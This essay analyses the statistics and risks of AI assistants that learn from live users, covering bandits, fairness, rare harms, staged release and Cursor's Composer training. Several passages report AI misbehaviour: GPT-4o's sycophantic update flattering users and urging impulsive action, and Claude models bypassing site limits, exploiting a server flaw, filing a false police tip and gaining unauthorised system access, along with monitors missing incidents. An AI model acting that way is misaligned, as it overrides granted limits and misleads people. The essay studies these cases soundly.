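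Seventeen yes-or-no features define 131,072 segments. If the features' effects on the slope are additive, the slope in every segment depends on only 18 numbers, one that applies to everyone and one for each feature. Every conversation then helps to estimate all 18. If the features are independent and each splits the users evenly, 100 million conversations with five-word changes give the slope of any segment with a standard error of about 0.004, compared with 0.36 from estimating each segment separately.

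This assumes that the effects of different features add together. But hurried experts may want shorter answers, while hurried beginners, who have no time to ask a second question, may want longer ones. The operator can allow for this by estimating an extra number for each of the 136 pairs of features, which raises the standard error to about 0.012. Allowing for every combination of features would bring back all 131,072 unknowns.

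The operator must also have recorded features that separate the 60 per cent from the 40 per cent. Otherwise, a contextual bandit predicts no effect for anyone.

### When varied users supply exploration for free

Differences between users can also help an operator learn. A *greedy* algorithm always picks what currently looks best for each user and never explores. With identical users, it can settle permanently on the wrong option. But if some users seem to want brief answers and others detailed ones, the algorithm keeps using both and collects data on each, without giving anyone an answer that looks worse for them.

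Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out when this is enough. Let *X* be the list of numbers that describes a user. Their condition, *covariate diversity*, is that for some λ₀ above zero and every list of weights *u*,

λ_min( E[*XX*ᵀ · 1{*X*ᵀ*u* ≥ 0}] ) ≥ λ₀

The term 1{*X*ᵀ*u* ≥ 0} keeps only the users whose weighted sum is zero or more. The matrix *XX*ᵀ, averaged over those users, measures how much they vary, and its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures the variation in the direction where they vary least. The condition therefore requires that however a weighted sum divides the users in two, those on each side still vary in every direction. A greedy choice between two options divides users in this way, so each option gets a steady share of users who are varied enough to reveal all of its weights.

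Bastani and colleagues prove that, with two options and some standard assumptions, the greedy algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. If the condition holds, caution in each interaction does almost no harm here, since the operator never has to give anyone an option that looks worse.

The condition fails if an option has some quality that is the same for everybody. To represent that quality, the operator includes a constant 1 in every user's description. A weighted sum that puts a large negative weight on this constant excludes all users, and the matrix becomes zero. In practice, a new option may do badly with its first few users by chance and so look worse for everyone. Nobody gets it after that, so the mistake stays uncorrected. With three or more options, even diverse users give no guarantee, because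 an option that looks second best for everyone never gets used.

The greedy algorithm can still succeed in these cases, but it isn't guaranteed to. Bastani and colleagues show that its chances improve with less noise, fewer options, larger differences between options and more random trials at the start. An operator with millions of users can easily run the initial trials, but thumbs-up scores are very noisy and an assistant has far more than two ways to answer.

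They therefore propose an algorithm called Greedy-First, which begins greedily, checks whether the users who receive each option remain varied enough, and switches to ordinary exploration if they don't. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, have since found an exact condition for greedy learning to succeed in the long run when the set of possible reward patterns is finite. The problems that meet this condition are easy, since almost any other algorithm succeeds on them too.

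The greedy algorithm has done better in practice than these warnings suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 public datasets in which it beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. For an assistant, I expect free exploration to work best on matters of taste, where each style appeals to some users. It is least reliable for improvements that help everyone, such as a more accurate way of answering medical questions, but a pooled experiment detects those best.

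Free exploration also lacks the protection of random assignment. If only experts receive brief answers, the operator has to use a formula fitted to experts to predict how much beginners would like them. A randomized trial would give brief answers to some beginners.

### Borrowing from similar users

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between one estimate for everyone and a separate estimate for each segment. Let *s* be the standard error of a segment's own slope, and ω the standard deviation of the true slopes across segments. If both the errors and the true slopes follow bell curves, the best estimate gives the segment's own result a weight of

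*w* = ω²/(ω² + *s*²)

and the overall average a weight of 1 − *w*. Noisy segments thus stay close to the average, while segments with plenty of data go their own way.

Let ω be 0.02, as large as the average slope. With 1,000 conversations and changes of 100 words, the weight *w* on the segment's own data is 0.62, so those data count for more than the average across segments. With five-word changes, *w* is 0.004, so a careful operator that pools correctly will treat all segments almost alike. Partial pooling keeps the operator from acting on noise, but it can't recover differences between segments that the changes were too small to reveal.

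The method also assumes that the average is a sensible starting point for every segment. In the example at the start of this section, the average effect is zero even though every user is affected. Pooling within each of the two groups would work better. If our 100,000 segments belonged to ten equally large types, each type would have ten million conversations, and five-word changes would be enough to estimate its slope with a standard error of 0.003. But the operator would have to find out which segments belong together, and the small trials are too noisy for that.

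*Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem for copies that work in similar but not identical environments. Each copy first acts at random for a while. The algorithm uses the results to estimate a hidden number for each environment, such as the strength of the wind. It then trains each copy on records from the others, taking more from those whose environments have similar numbers.

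In one test, three groups of 20 copies learned to steer towards a target whose position differed between groups. Sharing all the data equally hurt performance because copies learned from others with a different target. Copies that learned alone did worse than those that shared data according to similarity, but the lone learners trained on batches a third of the size, which may explain part of the gap. Seed sampling, which assumes identical environments, also did badly.

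Coordination still mattered when rewards were hard to find. In another version, the targets were far away and moving carried a penalty. Copies that shared data according to similarity but explored independently ended up staying still. When each copy drew its own random leaning at the start of an attempt, they spread out, found the targets and learned to reach them.

These groups were much easier to separate than users would be. The distance between any two groups' average hidden numbers was at least 25 times the typical spread within a group, whereas people's preferences vary gradually, without clear gaps. The random actions at the start are also too bold for a cautious operator to try on every new user.

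### Whether one person supplies enough data

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a single session holds too little data to train a model. A model can learn from a few examples in its context, the text it is currently working from, but learning by changing its weights takes far more. He says this is why shipped online learners such as Cursor's have all had the same objective for every user. He calculates that Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights, stores about 35 million times as much information per token (a word or part of a word) of context as per token of training data. This compares storage rather than learning, but it gives an idea of the gap.

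The table of standard errors supports Patel if the only feedback is a score. But a user who writes "shorter, please" tells the operator more about the right direction than 1,000 thumbs-ups on five-word changes.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such messages to update the weights, through a form of the self-distillation that Patel himself suggests as a way round the problem:

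1. The model answers, and the user writes back.
2. The same model, now shown the user's reply, recalculates how probable each token of its original answer should have been.
3. Training makes the tokens that gained probability more likely in future and the others less likely.

For example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. One complaint provides a separate signal for every token of the answer, whereas a thumbs-down provides one signal for the whole answer.

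Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters to write summaries for a user who liked them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions it beat the original model in more than 85 per cent of comparisons, and after 200 in more than 95 per cent. When they reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

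This refutes the strongest reading of Patel's point, that one person's data can't usefully change a model's weights. But the user was another language model, which also judged the results. The original model did about as well when its prompt described the user's preferences, so a few lines of notes could have conveyed nearly everything the model learned in training. In a separate test, the researchers used 14,000 conversations with real people, but they pooled them to improve the model for everyone.

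Such replies also don't replace exploration, because a user can complain about the answer on the screen but can't ask for a better one that nobody has thought of.

Current products mostly rely on notes. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Notes work well for recording that someone likes short answers. Patel is more concerned with knowledge of how a whole organisation works, which notes may not be enough to capture.

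Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes the software company C3 AI, which has its own programming system that public training data don't cover. Models that could only look up information about the system passed 11 per cent of the company's coding tests. Agents and tools raised this to around 60 per cent, but each response took about two minutes. Thomson Reuters tried LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights, but the model got worse at other tasks as it improved at the intended ones. The company now trains an open model on its own data in several stages. Both companies have far more data than one session provides, and they train their models separately from live use. Their experience therefore supports Patel on the harder kind of learning.

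#### Learning how to adapt

A third remedy uses many people's data to teach the model how to adapt, so that it needs little from each new person. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) have a model read a user's history in chunks and write guesses about the user's preferences, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. The model regularly compares the guesses from different chunks, merges those that agree and revises those that conflict. Self-distillation then trains the model to use these guesses in its answers.

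In one test, the model had to predict which flight a person would choose. The data came from 624 users with at most 25 interactions each, and the percentages of correct predictions were:

| | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.9 | 40.3 | 41.7 |
| Written guesses, no training | 47.9 | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Training on raw histories | 61.8 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Training with written guesses | 62.3 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

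Most of the improvement comes from training on hundreds of users. After that training, the written guesses add at most 1.6 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues also report that the approach carries over to new users and from flights to hotels.

A few interactions can be enough because the model only has to identify a user's type, which takes much less data than learning a preference from scratch. In principle, 17 yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 131,072 types, if each answer halves the number that remain. This approach assumes that new users resemble those in the training data and reveal their preferences in similar ways. Someone with unusual needs will probably get the treatment that suits the most similar type in that data.

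### Who bears the trials and who benefits

Suppose the operator tries the new explanations from the start of this section on 1,000 people. Among the 600 who like them, 60 more are satisfied than usual, and among the other 400, 60 fewer are. The average loss is zero, so the trial would stay within any budget for average losses. If the operator then gives each group the explanations that suit it, the first group keeps its gain, while the second returns to the old explanations and gets nothing to offset its losses during the trial.

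*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that one group's presence can make another worse off even when a single policy would be best for everyone. In its example, an algorithm recommends routes across two bridges. The majority, 95 per cent of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, but a few can use either.

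An optimistic algorithm favors the option it has less data on. When it serves everyone, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends those few people over the bottom one to collect more. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and send them over the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom one is. No algorithm can always match the better of these two outcomes.

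The harm is tiny in this example, though. The few with a choice are a quarter of 1 per cent of all users, and the two bridges differ in reward by only 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of users. With 100 million users, the total loss can't exceed about 25 units of reward, or 25 satisfied users. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, add that the harm would disappear in the long run if the difference in reward stayed fixed instead of shrinking as *T* grows. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that the harm nearly vanishes under a greedy algorithm if users' features vary enough.

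Baek and Farias describe a more persistent inequality. Suppose two groups can both use an uncertain option whose true value is 0.50. Group A also has a known alternative worth 0.52, and group B has one worth 0.60. Someone in A loses only 0.02 by trying the uncertain option, while someone in B loses 0.10. An algorithm that minimises total regret therefore runs practically all the trials on A, the group with the poorer alternative. B gets the results without taking part, while A gains nothing from sharing because it would have needed those trials anyway.

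To find a fairer division, they calculate how much each policy reduces each group's regret compared with learning alone, and choose the policy that maximises the product of these reductions. The product is zero if any group's regret isn't reduced, so the chosen policy can't leave a group out.

They applied this to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients, using records of 5,700 people. With patients grouped by race, the savings in regret were:

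| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total regret | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Fair division | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

The saving for group C more than triples, while the total saving falls by only 0.8 per cent. Group A's saving also rises, and only group B's falls. When patients are grouped by age instead, the fair division reduces the total saving by 6.1 per cent and helps the worse-off group much less, raising its saving from 13.1 to 15.4. Baek and Farias calculated these figures from a model fitted to the records, without treating any patients, so a live system that still had to learn the effects might not balance the groups as well. An operator would also have to decide which groups to protect before dividing the trials fairly among them.

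## Adding up rare and severe harms

A harm can be too rare to show up in any group's average and still happen every day. Suppose each interaction with an assistant carries a 1 in 100 million chance of severe harm, such as a dangerous answer about a medicine that the user then follows. Someone who uses the assistant a thousand times a year faces a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. But if the product has a billion interactions a day, the harm happens ten times daily on average.

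A limit on the risk per interaction therefore doesn't limit the total number of cases. To keep the total to one case a year, that product would need a risk of 1 in 365 billion per interaction, and a product ten times as popular would need a tenth of that risk.

### What a clean record shows

If the true rate of a harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* interactions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). The chance is 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After *n* interactions without a case, an operator can therefore rule out a rate above 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

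Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100 million takes 300 million conversations without harm. The product in the running example has ten million conversations a day, so the test takes 30 days if every conversation gets the new behaviour and eight years if only one in a hundred does. In either case, a behaviour that carries this risk will have harmed three people on average by the end of the test.

The calculation assumes that the operator notices every case. An assistant's operator often misses cases because the harm happens at home after the conversation ends. If the operator hears of only one case in ten, the absence of reported cases rules out only rates above 30/*n*.

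### Detecting a small increase

The baseline usually carries some risk too, so the operator needs to know whether a change increases it. With *n* interactions in each group and rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the difference between the two observed rates has a variance of about (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*. As in the formula for rare trials, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Each group then needs

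*n* = 7.84(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If the baseline harms 1.0 user per 10 million interactions, this gives:

| Rate under the new behaviour, per 10 million | Interactions in each group | Extra people harmed during the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16 billion | 165 |
| 1.5 | 780 million | 39 |
| 2.0 | 240 million | 24 |

Detecting the rise from 1.0 to 1.1 takes 33 days for a product with a billion interactions a day and nine years for ours, but 165 extra people are harmed in both cases. The number of extra harms is 7.84(2 + *r*)/*r*, where *r* is the relative increase (0.1 in the first row), so it doesn't depend on the number of users or the baseline rate. An operator that already knows the old rate exactly from its records can halve this number, but must assume that nothing else has changed since.

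Smaller changes make this worse. Suppose the added risk is proportional to the size of the change, so that a change a tenth as large raises the rate by 1 per cent instead of 10. Each group then needs 1.6 trillion interactions, and about 1,600 extra people are harmed before the operator has the same chance of noticing. The total loss was the same for every size of change when the operator was measuring the slope, but here the smallest change harms the most people if the operator waits for an answer. An operator that stops early harms fewer people but doesn't find out whether the change raised the rate.

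### Comparing gain with loss

The best answer length in the running example improves average quality by 0.002. Suppose it also added a 1 in 100 million chance of losing 200,000 units, where one unit is the difference between a satisfied user and a dissatisfied one. The expected loss would be 200,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.002, which cancels the gain.

Whether one death is as bad as 200,000 unhelpful answers is a moral question, and many people would set the number much higher. If it were 20 million, a 1 in 10 billion risk of death would be enough to cancel the gain.

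The operator can measure the gain far sooner than it can rule out the loss. Confirming an improvement of 0.002 takes 490,000 trials, but ruling out the 1 in 100 million risk takes 600 times as many. For a gain of *g* and a possible loss of *L*, the operator needs 3*L*/*g* interactions without the loss to show that the loss doesn't outweigh the gain. With *L* at 20 million, that is 30 billion interactions, or all of our product's conversations for more than eight years.

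Nobody would demand this much evidence before adding 20 words to an answer, because there is no plausible way for those words to kill anyone. In such cases, background knowledge provides most of the reason to think a change is safe. It provides less reason for a new way of answering medical questions, and even less for a system that varies thousands of settings at random, since nobody has thought about what each variation might do.

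User ratings are little help in detecting rare, severe harms. The worst possible score is 0, so a fatal answer can lower the total by at most one unit, no more than a dull answer can. A 1 in 100 million risk therefore changes the average score by at most 0.00000001, and by the formula for rare trials, detecting that change would take 20 quadrillion conversations. The operator has to look for severe harms separately, through complaints, expert reviews or automatic monitoring.

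### Heavy tails

Severe harms vary enormously in size. A distribution of losses is *heavy-tailed* if larger losses become rarer so slowly that a few extreme ones make up much of the average. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is only five times as rare:

| Size of loss | How often it happens | Cases per day in ten million conversations | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2% |
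| 10 | 1 in 500,000 | 20 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 in 2.5 million | 4 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 12.5 million | 0.8 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 62.5 million | 0.16 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 312.5 million | 0.03 | 51% |

The expected loss is 6,300 units a day. On about four days in five, neither of the two largest losses occurs, and the total averages only 1,500. About once a month, a single conversation causes a loss of 100,000. An operator that looks at a typical week will think the product is much safer than it is.

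The calculations for answer length used a standard deviation of 0.5 to work out how quickly an average converges. If the table here has no last row, the losses have no finite standard deviation. Each row would add twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the expected loss would be infinite. Real losses presumably have an upper limit, but then the average depends mostly on that limit, and the operator's records contain no information about where it is.

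### Losses that nobody can reverse

An operator that finds a new answer length works badly can return to the old one and stop the harm from growing. Learning by trial depends on the operator still being able to use what it learns. But a user who has taken the wrong dose of a medicine may not recover.

A small chance of a permanent loss also builds up over many rounds. Suppose each update makes a product 2 per cent better but carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that closes it for good. After 100 updates, there is a 37 per cent chance that the product is 7.2 times as good and a 63 per cent chance that it no longer exists. Counting a closed product as zero, the average outcome is 2.7 times as good as the original. An operator that maximises this average would keep updating, because each update raises it. After 500 updates, as many as Dailey and colleagues needed for their Sudoku puzzles,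 the average is 131 times as good as the original, but the chance that the product still exists is below 1 per cent.

### Independent harms and common causes

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users and each has a one-in-a-million risk of harm. If the harms are independent, about 100 people will be harmed, almost certainly between 70 and 130.

Now suppose the risk comes from what engineers call a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault affects every copy. Then there is a one in a million chance that all 100 million people are harmed, and otherwise nobody is. The average number of people harmed is still 100. A limit on the expected harm per user treats the two cases alike, although hospitals and courts can deal with 100 victims but not with 100 million.

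The operator also learns different things in the two cases. With independent harms, a test on a million users produces one case on average, and a larger test gives a better estimate. With a shared fault, a clean test on a million users shows that the fault was absent from that version on that day, which a clean test on one user would also have shown. Each update gives the operator a single observation, so *n* in the 3/*n* rule has to be the number of updates. A hundred updates without a disaster rule out only a risk above about 3 per cent per update, however many people used each version.

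In practice, the two kinds of risk are mixed. If 1 per cent of the one-in-a-million risk is shared, an ordinary year has 99 victims instead of 100, and there is a 1 in 100 million chance of harming everyone. Nobody could detect that chance by counting victims in ordinary years.

An advantage of small random perturbations is that copies trying different ones at the same time mostly fail separately, so a bad perturbation reaches only the users who happened to get it. This changes when the operator builds the best-scoring perturbation into every copy, because a flaw in it can then cause failures in all of them.

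### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update went through these steps. The company has published two accounts of it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whose bias is discussed in the section on shared conditions. It also included changes to the model's memory of its users and to how recent its data was.

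According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the combination may have made the model sycophantic. This is a weakness of many small experiments, because an operator that tests 20 changes separately has tested none of the 190 possible pairs.

OpenAI did test the combined model. Results generally looked good in both its *offline evaluations*, which run a model on prepared questions without live users, and its A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable results. It relied on the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

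The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI notes that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people took the model's advice.

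OpenAI noticed the fault and withdrew the update within days, which supporters of learning from live users can cite in their favor. But this fault was common enough for anyone to notice, and two days of monitoring would have been far too short to detect a harm that affects one conversation in 100 million.

The case also shows how little a company can learn about the risk of its next update. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. If April's was one of them, one of the five failed. That record is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 per cent, and having 500 million users doesn't narrow the range.

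OpenAI said it would block future launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and would consider a trial phase for volunteers. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### When one incident stops many trials

A failure can also hold up learning in trials where nothing went wrong. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had:

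- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

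One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it a false tip on 18 July while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

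Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Sizov (2026) adds in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* that the ban covers all internal evaluations and will last until the company is confident it can monitor its agents.

Anthropic was testing these models or using them for its own work, and they weren't exploring to learn from users. One class of incident that did little damage stopped a whole category of trials, most of which had presumably caused no trouble. The response would probably be similar in a system that did explore.

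Such halts limit what an operator can gain from having more users. Suppose one trial in ten billion causes an incident that halts all trials for 30 days. At a billion trials a day, the operator runs for ten days on average before each halt, which works out to 250 million trials a day overall. With ten times as many users, it runs for only one day before each halt, and the overall average rises only to about 320 million. The average can never exceed 333 million, because an operator of any size gets about ten billion trials per halt. To get more, it has to make incidents rarer or halts shorter, for example by fixing the cause each time.

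### Staged release, rollback and monitoring

One way operators can reduce these risks is a *staged release*, in which a few people get the new version first. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to select partners first, and have slowed or paused some training and releases.

A staged release works well against a shared fault that is obvious immediately. If the first stage contains 1 per cent of 100 million users, such a fault harms a million people instead of all of them, and a first stage of 1,000 people would limit the harm further. It doesn't work against a fault whose trigger is absent during the first stage. For example, a first stage in January would miss a wrong tax rule that matters only in April. A first stage limited to select partners may also miss faults, because partners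 may use a model differently from the general public.

Staged release gives less protection against rare independent harms. A stage with *n* interactions and no harm rules out only rates above 3/*n*, so a next stage ten times as large could still bring up to 30 expected cases. Doubling the size at each stage lowers that to six, but growing a thousandfold then takes ten steps instead of three, each with its own waiting time.

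A *rollback* restores an earlier version. It prevents further harm but doesn't undo harm already done, and it takes time. If an update adds a 1 in 10 million risk of harm to each interaction, and the product has a billion interactions a day, the update harms about 100 people a day. If the rollback is as slow as OpenAI's, the update could harm nearly 100 more people after the operator has decided to act.

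Monitoring can shorten the delay before that decision, but the monitor has to find a few severe harms among a great many interactions. Suppose it catches every severe harm and wrongly flags only one harmless interaction in a thousand. If there are a billion interactions a day and 1 in 100 million causes severe harm, the monitor will catch ten real cases a day and raise about a million false alarms.

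A monitor can also miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly, it relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed some tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among the missed tests.

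Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could search at this scale, but seven months passed before anyone found the January case.

All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The number of incidents therefore depended on how many tests shared the error, and the next error may affect no tests or thousands, so it would be a mistake to conclude that such an incident happens once in 120 million transcripts.

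These tests were supposed to be the safe alternative to experimenting on live users, so they also show that testing outside deployment carries risk. Harm can spread beyond the test environment if it isn't actually isolated.

### Estimating rare harms before release

Testing outside deployment is also limited by its size. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some questions, a model produces a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. An evaluation that asks each question a few times will usually miss these answers. OpenAI has a method that simulates deployment to estimate how common a behaviour will be, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method becomes too imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

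Researchers can search for the questions most likely to cause failures. But as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. A search may turn up a failure that would never occur in real use.

A standard solution is to deliberately make the rare outcome more common and then reweight the results. If a modified model gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real one, each case counts as a thousandth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines this kind of estimation with techniques for steering a model's behaviour, and its method needs only 5 per cent as many samples as ordinary repetition. This helps, but even if the same reduction held for much rarer harms, it would only reduce 300 million trials to 15 million.

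#### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that any one answer the model gives to that query is harmful. An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful, so if two queries both produce safe answers, it can't show that one would produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion.

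Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) follows a power law. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor, so *Q*(*n*) rises.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁵. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by 5/6. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase does the same, so the exponent is −4.17 for the worst query in 10,000 and −3.47 for the worst in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 3,000. In practice, the method fits a line through the ten highest values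 in the test, on a scale where this power law is a straight line.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. Their method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones. An underestimate can lead an operator to release something dangerous.

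They also forecast the chance that a whole deployment produces at least one harmful answer. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. With an error of that size, a forecast of ten harms a day could mean 200 a day or one every two days. Such a forecast is still much better than knowing only that 1,000 queries produced no harm.

The method worked on ordinary use as well as misuse. In multiple-choice tests, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a model was to choose an option that would, for example, increase its own power, when given the worst of many thousands of system prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's choices in such tests may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

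The main difficulty for a product with a billion interactions a day is how far the forecast has to extrapolate. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion interactions is a factor of a million, while the largest deployments in the study were only 1,000 times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, since a billion is only a little further along a logarithmic scale, but they couldn't check this because of the cost. Forecasts from ten data points also depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test.

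The study also assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same source. Users change what they ask as a model improves, and people who want to misuse it adapt to its defences. In a system that learns from live users, the model changes too, so each update needs new measurements. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment, which would help with both problems and could warn an operator before the first harmful answer.

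Someone also has to decide which behaviour to measure. An operator can calculate elicitation probabilities for dangerous instructions because it already knows it doesn't want the model to give them. By April 2025, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o but had no deployment evaluation that tracked it, so it had no measurements to forecast from.

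## Checking the estimate against products that learn from live users

Several companies already change their models in response to what live users do, and some have published results. Cursor's programming tool has two models that learn this way. Tab is a small, fast model that completes code as a programmer types. Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent, reading files, editing them and running commands to carry out a request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor first used live learning on Tab and found it "highly effective", but they give figures only for Composer.

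### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor calls its method real-time reinforcement learning. One cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer, and software in the editor records how users respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights in light of the rewards.
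4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has got significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts collecting data from that one.

The short cycle keeps the data current. Sessions with an old version show how users reacted to behaviour that the new version may no longer have. Jackson and colleagues say that training on this older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

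Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to see progress. Billions of tokens may also contain fewer lessons than one would expect. If a session takes 100,000 tokens, a billion tokens come from only 10,000 sessions, and each session may provide little more information than whether the user was happy.

An A/B test on the version called Composer 1.5 found these changes:

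| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay before the user gets a result | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no error ranges and don't report how many people took part, but random error is probably a minor problem. If half of all edits normally stay in the code and the 2.28 per cent is a relative change, the two versions differ by 1.14 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes about 30,000 edits in each group, which a popular code editor can collect quickly.

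More importantly, the post doesn't give the number of cycles behind the gain. If the gain took a week of continuous updates, each of the 34 cycles added about 0.07 per cent, but if it took only one cycle, live learning is far faster. The post also doesn't compare live learning with spending the same computing time on simulated tasks. The largest of the three improvements is in speed, which Cursor could have measured without any users.

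### One attempt at each task

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the next version, Composer 2, attempted each coding task several times, each time in a separate sealed-off environment. Training then made the choices in the better attempts more likely. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied much of the computing infrastructure, mentions 16 or 128 attempts per task in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Sequoia Capital's interview with him and Cursor's Federico Cassano. A live user's request gets only one attempt.

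Suppose half of all tasks are easy and the model succeeds at 90 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and it succeeds at 10 per cent. When a live attempt succeeds, the operator can't tell whether the model chose a good approach or the task was easy. The results have a variance of 0.25 across all tasks, but only 0.09 across attempts at a single task. An operator that can only compare different tasks therefore needs about 2.8 times as many attempts to measure the same effect. It can reduce this factor by predicting from each request how hard the task will be.

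Live updates are also slower. Dzhulgakov puts one step of simulated training at 5 to 15 minutes, so Cursor can run 20 to 60 steps in the time one live cycle takes. Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls the live method "pretty inefficient", partly because processors sit idle waiting for data. In simulation, the model can also try things that Cursor wouldn't want a customer to see.

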